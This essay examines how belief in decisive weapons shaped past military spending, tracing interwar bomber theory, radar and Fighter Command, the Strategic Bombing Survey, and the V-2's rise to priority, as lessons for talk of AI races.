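# How belief in decisive technology distorted past military investment, and what it implies for AI races

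## What it means to call a weapon decisive, and to call spending on it wasted

Governments have repeatedly spent large sums on a new weapon because they believed it would win a war or settle a rivalry, or that an enemy was about to get it first. In 1943, for example, Nazi Germany was developing the V-2, which became the first ballistic missile to enter service. The United States government's AI action plan of July 2025 similarly presents artificial intelligence as a race. RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) summarizes the plan as predicting that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how technology executives had pressed this view on Washington for years.

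The rocket programme of 1943 and the AI budgets of 2026 both raise the question of how much it is reasonable to spend on a technology that might decide the outcome, when nobody can yet test what it will do or see clearly how far the rival has got. "Decisive" and "wasted" each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement about particular weapons comes from switching between those meanings.

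### Battle, war and lasting dominance

A decisive technology is one that people believe can win a war or settle a contest between states largely by itself. The words "largely by itself" matter most, since hardly anyone doubts that better weapons help. The American military analyst Trevor Dupuy thought it dangerous for leaders to neglect technology, but he did not think that technology itself had decided success or failure on the battlefield. He saw nuclear weapons as the one possible exception, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018).

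People call a weapon decisive if it wins a battle, wins a war, or gives its owner lasting dominance, which are very different achievements. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a study of American weapons programmes, credits precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and networked command with the 100-hour ground victory over Iraq in 1991. A more mature version of the same methods quickly broke Iraq's regular forces in 2003, but did little to achieve the war's political aims once an insurgency began. Bartholomees writes in *Theory of Victory* that the United States was acquiring a reputation for being "tactically and operationally superb but strategically inept".

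The British-American strategist Colin Gray explained why success in battle does not automatically achieve the goals of policy. In *Weapons for Strategic Effect* (2001), he argued that technology is useful only through what the threat or use of force contributes to those goals, and that many other things contribute to them as well. Between 1910 and 1960, the striking range of warships grew from about 10 miles to about 1,200. Gray doubted that navies were much more powerful at the end of that period, because nuclear deterrence had emerged and navies faced competition from land-based missiles and aircraft. Gray's *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2002) discusses victory separately at the operational, strategic and political levels.

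Lasting dominance is a much larger claim. Writers on AI call it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to neutralise every rival and dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one school of experts who predict that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain such a lead. Unlike the claim that a weapon will win a battle or a war, this prediction assumes that something will stop rivals from copying or countering the technology. Gray thought that new weapons must provoke competitive responses abroad, and strategists call the mistaken belief that a rival will not respond the fallacy of the last move. Believers in decisive AI reply that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows by itself. Whether or not they are right, a weapon's record in battle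 is weak evidence that it would bring permanent dominance.

### The phrase "wonder weapon"

"Decisive" describes a belief about a weapon, so we need evidence of what people believed at the time. "Wonder weapon", the usual label for the V-2 and its relatives, is poor evidence. The historian Hermione Giffard traced the phrase in *Might and Right*, an essay for Shells and Pebbles, and found no instance of it in centralised Nazi propaganda, which instead used the adjectives "new", "miracle", "secret" and "revenge". People did use the phrase during the war, and Anne Frank wrote a Dutch form of it in her diary on 27 June 1944. (She must have meant the V-1 flying bomb, which had begun falling on London two weeks earlier. Giffard takes her to mean the V-2, but Germany did not use that missile against London until September 1944.) In printed books the phrase became common only after the war, in English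 sooner than in German. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and Walter Dornberger, who had run the V-2 programme, helped to spread it, and both had reputations to protect.

Neufeld (2020) disagrees with Giffard, writing in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* that the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels was promising *Wunderwaffen* from 1943. Giffard's case about his use of the word looks stronger, because she searched Goebbels's papers for it. But the two historians disagree less on the substance than it seems, since Giffard accepts that Goebbels hinted in print, as late as February 1945, at a weapon that would turn the war.

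Giffard also argues that historians who start from the label tend to assume the regime wanted advanced weapons for their military superiority. From her own research on the German jet engine, she concluded that it was built as a cheaper but inferior substitute for the piston engine. The existence of an exotic weapon therefore doesn't prove that anyone expected it to be decisive. To show that, we need to look at what officials wrote and what they gave up to pay for the weapon.

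### Two errors, alone or together

A state that spends too much on a supposedly decisive weapon has usually overrated either what the weapon will do or how close a rival is to having it. The modern argument for racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) depends on getting both judgements right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists among the argument's assumptions that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage and that some other actor is racing, or soon will be. Losing the race would be much less terrible if AGI did not confer that advantage, and there would be no urgent need to race if nobody else were racing or about to start.

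The two errors are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Realistic view of the rival | Overrated rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic view of the weapon** | Precision-guided weapons: built to offset a Soviet army that really was larger, and effective in 1991 | The atomic bomb: it worked, but the German bomb that its builders feared did not exist |
| **Overrated weapon** | The V-2: a one-ton warhead on a missile too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a large urban area | Hypersonic missiles, perhaps: modest results in combat, and alarm at a Chinese test that missed by 24 miles |

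The hypersonic example has the weakest evidence. Hypersonic missiles are manoeuvrable and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* notes that only Russia has used them in combat, that Ukraine intercepted many, and that the rest did not do significantly more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. The figure for how far the Chinese missile missed comes from an opinion piece, Progressive Hub's *Sober Assessment of Hypersonic Missile Dangers Needed, Not Hyperbole*, which objects to an American general's comparison of the test with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. But China did fly the missile, and one war is little evidence for dismissing a class of weapon, so a reader could reasonably mark that cell as uncertain.

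Overrating a rival can mean believing in a race that does not exist, or believing that a real race is closer than it is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns of both, and adds that leaders who think they are barely ahead will accept dangers they would otherwise refuse, a harm that does not appear in any budget. Trials and independent engineers can correct an inflated view of a weapon, but only intelligence about the rival can correct a false gap, which is a lead that people believe in and act on though it does not exist. People can also underrate a technology or a rival. In 1977, American auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it, and the American armed forces now worry about depending on it too much.

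### Three ways to measure waste

The broadest measure of waste is opportunity cost, which is what the same money, labour and materials could have produced in their best other use. By this standard a weapon can work exactly as designed and still be a waste. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) applies the measure even to the American atomic bomb project, which took 0.4 per cent of the country's gross domestic product in 1944, resources that could have gone to other war production. The best other use is hard to establish, because a physicist cannot immediately do a tank mechanic's job and money from a cancelled project may go to something worse. An estimate therefore has to name the alternative and show that the resources could have moved to it.

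The cost-exchange ratio divides what a weapon costs its user by what it costs the enemy in damage and countermeasures. A ratio below one means the weapon costs the enemy more than its user. Journalists generally use a narrower version, the price of an interceptor divided by the price of its target. Their favourite example is the US Navy firing a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone launched by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* calls that comparison misleading. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* uses other estimates of what Houthi drones and missiles cost, gets ratios between 2:1 and 100:1, and argues that the calculation should include the value of whatever the interceptor saved. If a $2,000 drone has a one in a hundred chance of doing $1 billion of damage to a warship, the expected loss is $10 million,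 five times the price of the $2 million missile.

The ratio leaves out attacks that never happen. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that air defence justifies its cost mostly by keeping enemy bombers away. A weapon that nobody can stop may also cost the enemy less than one that can be stopped with effort. The Allies had no defence against the V-2 in flight and so, as Neufeld observes, they diverted fewer resources to stopping it.

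Cost per tonne of explosive delivered is the narrowest measure, and the best for comparing a missile with a bomber. For a one-shot weapon:

cost per tonne = unit cost ÷ (payload × reliability)

Reliability here is the fraction of weapons launched that reach the target area. For a reusable weapon:

cost per tonne = cost of losing an aircraft and its crew ÷ tonnage carried over its expected life

If one sortie in fifty ends in a loss, an aircraft lasts fifty sorties on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rocket costs 100, carries one tonne and arrives half the time, so each tonne delivered costs 200. A bomber and crew cost 2,000, carry four tonnes and last fifty sorties, so they deliver 200 tonnes at 10 per tonne. The bomber remains cheaper per tonne until the loss rate reaches 40 per cent, when it lasts only two and a half sorties on average. Including the cost of fuel, bombs,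 airfields and escorts would narrow the gap.

Development costs would narrow it further, and they bring in the length of the war. Thomas Hamilton of RAND, an American research institute, worked this out in *Expendable Missiles vs. Reusable Platform Costs and Historical Data* (2012), comparing a new stealthy strike aircraft with cruise missiles fired from a converted airliner. In his model each system has a fixed development cost, a cost for aircraft that rises with the number of strikes per day, and a cost for munitions that rises with the total number of strikes. The aircraft costs $15 billion more to develop. Each strike by missile costs $3.95 million more in munitions. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of days of war, D, at which the systems cost the same, for I strikes per day:

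D = 3,797 ÷ I + 5.75

At 1,000 strikes a day, the aircraft pays for itself after about nine and a half days. (Hamilton seems to have got the constant wrong, since his own inputs put it nearer 4.8, but the error doesn't matter much.) He finds that, in general, relying on expendable weapons alone becomes costly in wars of more than about ten days. Germany had been at war for five years when it fired its first V-2 at London. Hamilton did not consider whether the aircraft would survive. In a later RAND study of small drones, *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* (2021), he found that the expendable version makes sense only if its owner will use it no more than a few times, if losses stay high for long periods, or if recovery is very expensive.

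Cost per tonne of explosive treats a tonne that lands in a field the same as a tonne that hits a factory, even though the hit on the factory is worth more. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses cost per target struck for Russia's drone war against Ukraine, which is a better measure where someone has recorded the hits. None of these measures counts the forced labourers who died making German missiles.

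### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A programme can turn out to be a waste even if the people who approved it made a reasonable decision given what they knew at the time.

People often judge a decision by its outcome even when they agree that they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients and adds five years to life expectancy. The students rated the choice 0.85 on average when they read that the patient lived and −0.05 when they read that he died, though the odds were the same in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among those who said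 that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey allow, however, that outcomes are fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has reason to deceive, and when a run of similar decisions lets people learn the odds. Weapons programmes often meet both conditions. Their files stay secret for decades, and officials who want money have a motive to hide their doubts. A long string of failed weapons is therefore somewhat better evidence of how well a government chooses than a single failure, from which we can learn little.

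Whether spending was wasted also depends on which decision is being judged. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew of the German effort, and also that their fear was mistaken. Both claims can be true. But a government should also be judged on what it could have found out with reasonable effort, and it decides whether to continue a long programme each time it sets a budget. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build a bomb. The American project ran for another three years, and the decision to continue it in 1944 has to be justified separately, using the evidence that the government had or could have obtained by then.

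## Faith in the bomber, 1921 to 1945

Between the world wars, many airmen and politicians believed that bombers would decide the next war within days or weeks by wrecking cities and factories that no army or navy could protect. We can check this belief unusually well because its leading theorist put numbers on it and the American government later sent more than a thousand people to find out what the bombs had done.

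### The theory and its arithmetic

The Italian officer and theorist Giulio Douhet assumed in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Ten tonnes would cover a circle 500 metres across. With casings, the bombs would weigh 20 tonnes, which ten aircraft could carry. Fifty such groups could destroy 50 depots, railway junctions or town centres a day. Douhet expected the people being bombed to rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had finished mobilising.

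He admitted that bombers would never be as accurate as artillery, but thought this didn't matter because the targets would be large. His calculation still depended on crews spreading their bombs evenly over the circle, with hardly any falling outside it.

Douhet also used arithmetic to argue against defence. If an attacker can choose among twenty targets, a defender who doesn't know which is next must guard each one with a force equal to the whole attacking fleet, and so needs twenty times as many aircraft. He thought fighters waiting on the ground would take off too late, and fighters searching the sky would probably miss the bombers. He therefore considered anti-aircraft guns and defensive fighters a waste, and advised governments to accept being bombed while they bombed the enemy harder.

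Douhet's evidence about morale was thin. He cited a panic in Brescia that began when a mourner at a funeral for air-raid victims mistook a bird for an aeroplane. His scheme relied heavily on poison gas, which neither side dropped on European cities in the Second World War, so nobody has tested it in full. He criticised the generals of 1914 for failing to see that better firearms favoured the defender, but he committed the fallacy of the last move by not seriously considering that a later invention might favour the defender in the air.

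British airmen had reached similar conclusions before Douhet published. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, a thesis on the origins of British policy, reprints their papers. In June 1918 Frederick Sykes, the chief of the air staff, told the Imperial War Cabinet that air power gave the best and quickest return on national spending. That December Hugh Trenchard, who had commanded the British bombers attacking Germany, reported that the "moral" effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by 20 to 1, but he showed no calculation. His force had dropped 550 tons of bombs in about five months, 220 of them on airfields. He had already explained that it was too small to destroy an industrial centre, so morale was the only large result he could claim. Intelligence teams who inspected the targets found much less damage than the official account suggested.

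Trenchard went on to lead the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, when the army and navy wanted their aircraft back. A separate air force needed a job that only it could do, and bombing cities was the obvious candidate. The historian Tami Davis Biddle blames the survival of the theory's assumptions on cognitive error, bias and the organisational interests of airmen. It is hard to say how much of this was strategic misrepresentation (deliberate optimism to win money) and how much was sincere belief in what suited them.

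American airmen developed a different theory. They taught that an economy is a web, in which the loss of a few vital industries would bring down the rest, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (2011) explains. Their theory depended on bombers fighting their way to particular factories without escorts and hitting them in daylight, rather than on civilians panicking.

The most famous statement of the theory came from Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister who would have liked to abolish air forces. In November 1932, while a senior minister, he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, argued mainly from the size of the sky. Defenders of a large town would have to search sectors that could span hundreds of cubic miles, and could not put up enough fighters to catch aircraft crossing even 100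 cubic miles of cloud and fog. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

People who agreed with Baldwin that "the bomber will always get through" could disagree completely about what to do. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which nobody on either side disputed the phrase. Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed parity in the air, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that air armaments were futile.

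### What the belief bought

For most of the interwar period, spending on bombers lagged behind faith in them. A British plan of 1923 provided for 52 home squadrons, about two-thirds of them bombers, but in 1932 Baldwin agreed with a critic that Britain had never carried out its programme of those years. In the United States, army leaders controlled the money and did not share the airmen's enthusiasm. The country had 27 heavy bombers when war began in Europe in September 1939. Over the next two years it built about 21,000 more aircraft, but only 374 of them were heavy bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

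The large sums came during the war. Britain devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces, Germany 40 per cent and the United States 35 per cent, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). Those shares cover aircraft of every kind. America's heavy bombers alone numbered 34,625 and cost $9.2 billion, or about $266,000 each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The $9.2 billion was a fifth of what the army's air forces spent and 5 per cent of the $183 billion the country spent on armaments.

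The 5 per cent is a poor measure of what strategic bombing cost. It is a purchase price, so it leaves out crews, fuel, bombs, airfields and escort fighters, but it includes the bombers that the United States used against Japan.

### Radar and the problem of finding bombers

Douhet and Baldwin both thought defence hopeless because defenders could not find the bombers. If defenders could see a raid coming, Douhet's multiplication by twenty would no longer apply. Fighters could wait on the ground until someone knew where the raid was heading, and the same squadrons could protect many targets.

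In February 1935 the British radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt proposed locating aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Hugh Dowding, then in charge of the RAF's research, wanted a demonstration before he would pay for development. Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver in a field near a BBC transmitter and detected a bomber several miles away. The first grant was about £10,000. By the outbreak of war, some twenty radar stations covered the southern and eastern approaches to Britain.

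Radar by itself would have produced a confusing stream of partial sightings. Dowding, who took over the RAF's Fighter Command in 1936, built an organisation that turned the sightings into orders:

1. Radar stations on the coast telephoned the position, height and estimated size of each formation to a central filter room.
2. Staff there worked out which reports from different stations referred to the same aircraft, and passed a single track to the operations rooms.
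3. Volunteer observers followed the raid by eye and ear once it had crossed the coast, because the radar stations faced out to sea.
4. Controllers chose which squadrons to send up, and directed them by radio until the pilots could see the enemy.

Germany also had good radar sets in 1940 but had not yet linked them to its fighters in this way. That summer the German air force failed to win control of the air over southern England, and Britain stayed in the war.

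British spending had begun to shift before anyone could be sure the system would work. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, minister for the coordination of defence, overrode the air staff and gave fighters priority over bombers, partly because fighters were much cheaper.

The system did not stop every bomber. Fighters could rarely find their targets in the dark, and German aircraft did great damage to British cities at night in the winter of 1940 to 1941. But defenders only need to shoot down enough bombers to make the attacker's losses unsustainable. On 14 October 1943, 228 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, damaged them severely and lost 62 of their number. At that rate, a bomber would last fewer than four sorties on average. Although the bombers had got through, these losses led the Americans to suspend deep raids without escorts.

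Radar was a good investment partly because it supplied the one thing that an existing force of fighters lacked. Its inventors also made a modest claim that they could test in a field for very little money, whereas only a war could test Douhet's. And radar had many other uses. In the spring of 1943, for instance, warships and radar-equipped patrol bombers sank German submarines faster than the German navy could bear. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give radar between 1930 and 1945 as an example of a technology that benefits a whole military system but that individual services underfund because they do not receive all the gains.

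### Auditing the bombs

The American secretary of war set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944, on President Roosevelt's instructions. Its chairman, Franklin D'Olier, ran an insurance company, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Survey teams followed the front into Germany and inspected several hundred factories, cities and other areas, but they could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. They found production records that let them compare output before and after a raid. They also questioned Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, and interviewed a cross-section of civilians in western and southern Germany.

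The Survey was more independent than most reviews of a weapon, though not entirely so. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the idea for it to Muir Fairchild, an American general who had taught the theory of precision bombing before the war. The air force also wanted to use the results to plan its own future, so the Survey's unflattering findings deserve particular weight.

One of them concerned accuracy. Only about 20 per cent of the bombs that crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A circle of that radius is slightly wider than the one Douhet expected ten aircraft to cover evenly. The British had done worse at night. A study of photographs in the summer of 1941 showed that only about one bomber in five got within five miles of its target. In February 1942 the RAF formally adopted whole cities as targets because it could find few smaller ones.

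Attacks on cities before the autumn of 1944 had no substantial effect on German war production. Factories mostly stood on the edges of towns, and output usually recovered within weeks. Civilians lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that they would have voted to end the war if they could. But they lived in a police state, and they kept going to work. Douhet had assumed that misery would lead to revolt, and had given little thought to how a government might prevent it. The British raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943, which destroyed about a third of the city's houses, came closest to supporting his view. Speer told Hitler that more attacks like them might bring the war to a rapid end. The RAF went on to wreck one large city after another, but no later raid shocked the country as much.

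The American theory of vital industries did not do much better at first. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from the Schweinfurt area, and the first raid, in August 1943, cut September's output there to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The Germans then used up stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and moved production elsewhere. The factories' machine tools had survived much better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944 output had returned to its old level, and the investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production. Speer thought heavier attacks would have worked, and he may have been right, but the Americans could not safely return for four months.

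German aircraft production rose under attack. The air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942, before the raids on aircraft factories, and 39,807 in 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) estimates that bombing denied Germany about 18,000 more between July 1943 and December 1944. Reported output over those eighteen months was 53,000, so the estimate implies that Germany lost about a quarter of what it might have built. The report attributes half of the loss to destruction and half to the inefficiency of scattering production among small sites. Output still rose because German managers had planned the increase months earlier and most of their factories had been working a single shift, with at least as much capacity idle as in use.

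The 18,000 figure is much less certain than the 39,807. It comes from comparing actual production with an estimate of what the industry could have achieved, and it includes the effects of every kind of attack. The investigators left open how much the raids on aircraft factories had contributed. They also acknowledged that Germany might not have had the fuel or pilots to use the extra aircraft.

Each side had underestimated the other's aircraft production. Allied intelligence predicted that Germany would produce 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true figure. Hitler and Göring had accurate information about American production plans but dismissed it as impossible. States can therefore underestimate an enemy's production as well as fear a gap that does not exist.

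### Oil, railways and the escort fighter

The German air force was defeated mostly in combat. From December 1943 the Americans had a long-range fighter, the P-51 Mustang, that could accompany bombers deep into Germany. Early in 1944 commanders told escort pilots to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. The bombers attacked targets that Germany had to defend, and the escorts shot down the defenders. By American claims, Germany lost more than 1,100 fighters in each of the first three months of the year. Factories could replace the aircraft but not the experienced pilots. On D-Day, 6 June 1944, the German air force had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the landings in France. Bombers had helped to win control of the air, but with the help of escorts that American doctrine had considered unnecessary.

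Once the defences had weakened, bombers could return to the same target until it stayed out of action. Synthetic fuel plants were large and hard to disperse, and they supplied nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel. Their aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. Bombers attacked Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times, flying 6,552 sorties and dropping 18,328 tons of bombs, yet its production still averaged 9 per cent of capacity over the year. Douhet had said that one attack should destroy an objective completely, and had allowed 20 tonnes of bombs for each circle. Leuna covered many such circles, but far fewer than the roughly 900 for which that tonnage should have been enough.

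The fuel shortage grounded aircraft, cut short the training of new pilots and stranded tanks. The fuel plants also made much of the nitrogen for explosives, and by the end of the war German factories were filling shells partly with rock salt.

Attacks on railways and canals from September 1944 did still more damage. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August to 214,000 in early March 1945, and coal stopped reaching the factories and power stations that ran on it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called this "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". So the American idea of an economy as a web was partly right, though airmen had chosen the wrong targets at first and had expected them to be much easier to destroy. They may also have missed a good target in power stations. The Allies never made these a priority, partly because they believed,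 wrongly according to the Survey, that the German grid could easily reroute electricity.

### Was the bombing decisive?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe", and substantial evidence supports this. Air power made the invasion of France possible, helped to defeat the submarines and brought the German economy close to collapse. The investigators thought that German armies would have had to stop fighting within a few months even without an invasion of Germany itself.

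Phillip Meilinger, the retired American pilot who wrote the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, also counts what the bombing forced Germany to spend on defence. He puts this at a third of the war economy by D-Day, including a million workers making anti-aircraft guns and another two and a half million clearing rubble, repairing damage and moving factories. In his view the campaign was certainly worth its cost, and the main mistake was the army's refusal to buy heavy bombers sooner.

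These are good reasons to call the bombing important, but they don't show that the theory was right. The Survey's verdict covers all air power, including fighters over the battlefield and patrols at sea. A decisive technology is also supposed to win largely by itself, but the bombers worked alongside armies in France and a Soviet army that was destroying German divisions in the east. Nearly 86 per cent of the bombs that the Americans dropped on Germany fell after D-Day, almost five years into a war that bombers were supposed to finish in days. Even then, Allied troops overran the German front before the full effects of the economic collapse had reached it.

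Meilinger's point about buying bombers earlier is also doubtful. More heavy bombers in 1942 would still have had no long-range escort, and would probably have suffered heavy losses like those at Schweinfurt.

Britain and the United States each lost about 79,000 airmen, and together they lost some 40,000 aircraft. Their bombs killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and made 7.5 million homeless. It is hard to say whether other spending would have achieved more. Between 1940 and 1943 Britain had few other ways to attack Germany directly, which weakens the case for spending the money on its army instead. The better alternative was probably to use aircraft differently, such as for patrols against submarines, and above all to start work on long-range escorts earlier. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey proposed a version of the cost-exchange ratio as its test, in which a successful attack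 must use up many more hours of the enemy's work than of the attacker's, but its summary does not work out the comparison.

A technology can therefore justify much of the money spent on it even if its promoters oversold it. The bomber became useful when the Allies had thousands of them, fighters to protect them, and enough information to stop bombing the wrong targets. Douhet had also wanted combat aircraft to protect the bombers, and he called the choice of targets the most delicate task in air warfare. But he expected about a thousand aircraft to win a war in days, and he advised against seeking out enemy aircraft in the air, which is largely how the Americans won air superiority. It also helped that the Allied governments never fully believed him. Some airmen hoped bombing alone would win the war quickly, but Allied strategy was based on an invasion. If Britain had treated spending on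 air defence as waste, as Douhet recommended, it might well have had no airfields left from which to bomb Germany in 1944.

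## How the V-2 won its resources, 1929 to 1943

The German army had no bombers of its own, but by June 1943 it had persuaded Hitler to rank a missile for bombarding cities above every other weapon in the war economy. It had never shown that the missile would be worth the cost. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, used the army's own files to trace the programme's funding decisions one by one. He found that most earlier histories had relied on the memoirs of Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, which left out a good deal.

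### A longer-range gun

Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of the army's ordnance office, had worked on the Paris Gun. In the spring of 1918 it fired about 320 shells into Paris from 80 miles away, to little effect. Becker hoped rockets could carry more explosive further than any gun. From 1929 he had a few junior officers, including Dornberger, study solid-fuel rockets, and they soon moved on to more powerful liquid-fuelled ones. In 1932 they recruited Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student, from an amateur rocket group in Berlin.

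*Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) puts the early budget for the rocket work at no more than 80,000 marks a year. Secrecy protected even these small sums from scrutiny. Dornberger recalled that budget officials once asked why his office had bought Christmas sparklers in midsummer. His staff wanted them for igniting rocket engines, but said only that they were for "secret experiments", and the officials gave up.

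Rivalry between the services then made the programme much larger. In 1935 the air force, which wanted rocket engines for its aircraft, agreed to share a research centre with the army. It promised five million marks, and Becker promised six million so that the army would not look like the junior partner. The two services chose a site at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast and committed the money before Dornberger and von Braun had settled even the outline of the missile.

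In 1936 Dornberger required the missile to carry a one-tonne warhead 270 kilometres, twice the range of the Paris Gun with a hundred times its payload. Werner von Fritsch, the army's commander-in-chief, approved the idea. He and his successor, Walther von Brauchitsch, had both been artillery officers in the First World War, and Neufeld thinks such men overrated the missile because they saw it as an extension of their own weapon. Comparing it with a gun made it look better than it was, because a bomber could carry at least as much explosive and could usually fly again the next day.

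In November 1938 Brauchitsch ordered a factory next to the research centre, without consulting Hitler. The planners wanted a model plant, with a new harbour, railway lines and a town for the workers, and estimated that construction would cost 180 million marks. No missile of the kind it was meant to build had flown, and none would fly successfully until October 1942, so Dornberger was asking for a factory years before anyone could know exactly what it would have to make. He wanted to start early because he expected private firms to struggle to mass-produce something so unfamiliar. Flights of a smaller test rocket from 1938 also suggested that his engineers could solve the main problems.

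### Promises in return for priority

On 5 September 1939, four days after Germany invaded Poland, Brauchitsch signed an order, apparently drafted by Dornberger, declaring the project urgent for national defence. Once again he did so without asking Hitler. In return, he wanted the missile ready for use by September 1941 instead of 1943, and Dornberger agreed. A month later Becker decided that the factory should be complete by the end of May 1941, which would take 9,000 construction workers.

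Some of this was technological optimism. The engineers honestly underestimated how long the work would take, because nobody had built a large ballistic missile before. But Neufeld concludes that Dornberger, more than anyone, accepted unrealistic deadlines to keep the programme alive, which is strategic misrepresentation. The deadlines also damaged the design. The engine, for example, went into production with eighteen small fuel injectors because the engineers had no time to perfect a single large one.

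Hitler first intervened on 20 November 1939, when he cut the project's steel from 6,000 tonnes a month to 2,000. The Polish campaign had left the army short of ammunition, and he wanted the ordnance office to deal with that first. He let development continue, but the cut reduced the factory from three assembly buildings to one, with a planned output of 500 missiles a year.

Dornberger protested that month and the next, and called the missile a "perhaps decisive weapon". It is hard to see how he could have believed this of 500 missiles a year. They would have delivered at most 500 tonnes of explosive, a small fraction of what Allied bombers later dropped on the Leuna fuel plant alone. A specification of January 1940 listed targets such as warehouses, airfields and railway yards. Dornberger was relying on theoretical calculations that the missile would land within a kilometre of its aiming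 point, and even that accuracy would have been poor for attacking a warehouse.

For the next year the project rose and fell in a priority system that nobody really controlled. In July 1940 Göring issued a new list that omitted Peenemünde. After two weeks of panic, officials readmitted the missile as a munition in short supply. At the end of September it fell to the third level, and suppliers began writing to say that they could not fulfil their contracts. By mid-October it was back at the second. Meanwhile each service pushed its own contracts into the top level until there were too few workers and materials even for those. The authorities then created a new level above it, which the services overloaded in the same way.

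This disorder delayed Dornberger but protected him. Brauchitsch could start a huge project on his own authority, and Hitler disliked choosing between his subordinates, so the missile rarely had to compete openly with the alternatives. In March 1942 the air force asked for a theoretical study of the missile's value, but Hitler refused.

### A new purpose for the same missile

In June 1941, just before he invaded the Soviet Union, Hitler ordered industry to shift production from the army to the air force. Fritz Todt, Speer's predecessor as armaments minister, set out to cut the army's building projects. He complained that Dornberger's staff had built themselves "a paradise" at Peenemünde, with clubs, apartments and the most expensive factory halls imaginable.

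Dornberger responded by presenting the missile as a substitute for the bomber. In a memorandum of 27 June he argued that it could relieve the air force in attacks on England, "especially London and the port cities". He wrote that it could strike by day or night in any weather, and that the British would have no defence. The memorandum is the earliest surviving ordnance document to propose the missile for terror bombing, although a general's diary from September 1939 mentions London and poison gas in connection with a long-range rocket. By March 1942 Dornberger was promising that the missile would cause panic.

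The missile had hardly changed, but Dornberger had found a purpose for it that suited the politics of 1941 and made accuracy matter less. He had also adopted the airmen's belief that bombing would break civilian morale, just after German bombers had spent a winter attacking British cities without forcing Britain to make peace. By his own account, the air force's heavy losses over Britain made him think of using the missile this way, but he seems not to have asked what the raids had achieved.

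Brauchitsch arranged a meeting with Hitler on 20 August 1941. Dornberger and von Braun showed a film, described the damage the missile would do to morale, and discussed a two-stage version that might reach America. Hitler called the missile revolutionary and said that using only a few thousand a year would be unwise; he wanted hundreds of thousands.

Hitler was right that a small number of missiles would achieve little. The planners soon worked out that building as many as he wanted was impossible, because it would take up Germany's entire aircraft industry. The missile therefore could not be decisive, but the planners did not draw that conclusion. Nobody told Hitler when they eventually settled on 5,000 a year.

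The meeting still gave Dornberger most of what he wanted. The factory now had top priority, as the research centre already did, but Hitler withheld permission for mass production until the missile was shown to work. Three weeks later Todt, who seemed barely aware of Hitler's decision, threatened to recommend that all building at Peenemünde stop.

### Approval for production

The first two launches, in June and August 1942, failed. In late September Dornberger warned his staff that Hitler did not believe in the guidance system, that Speer doubted them too, and that the head of army ordnance was beginning to. On 3 October a missile flew 190 kilometres.

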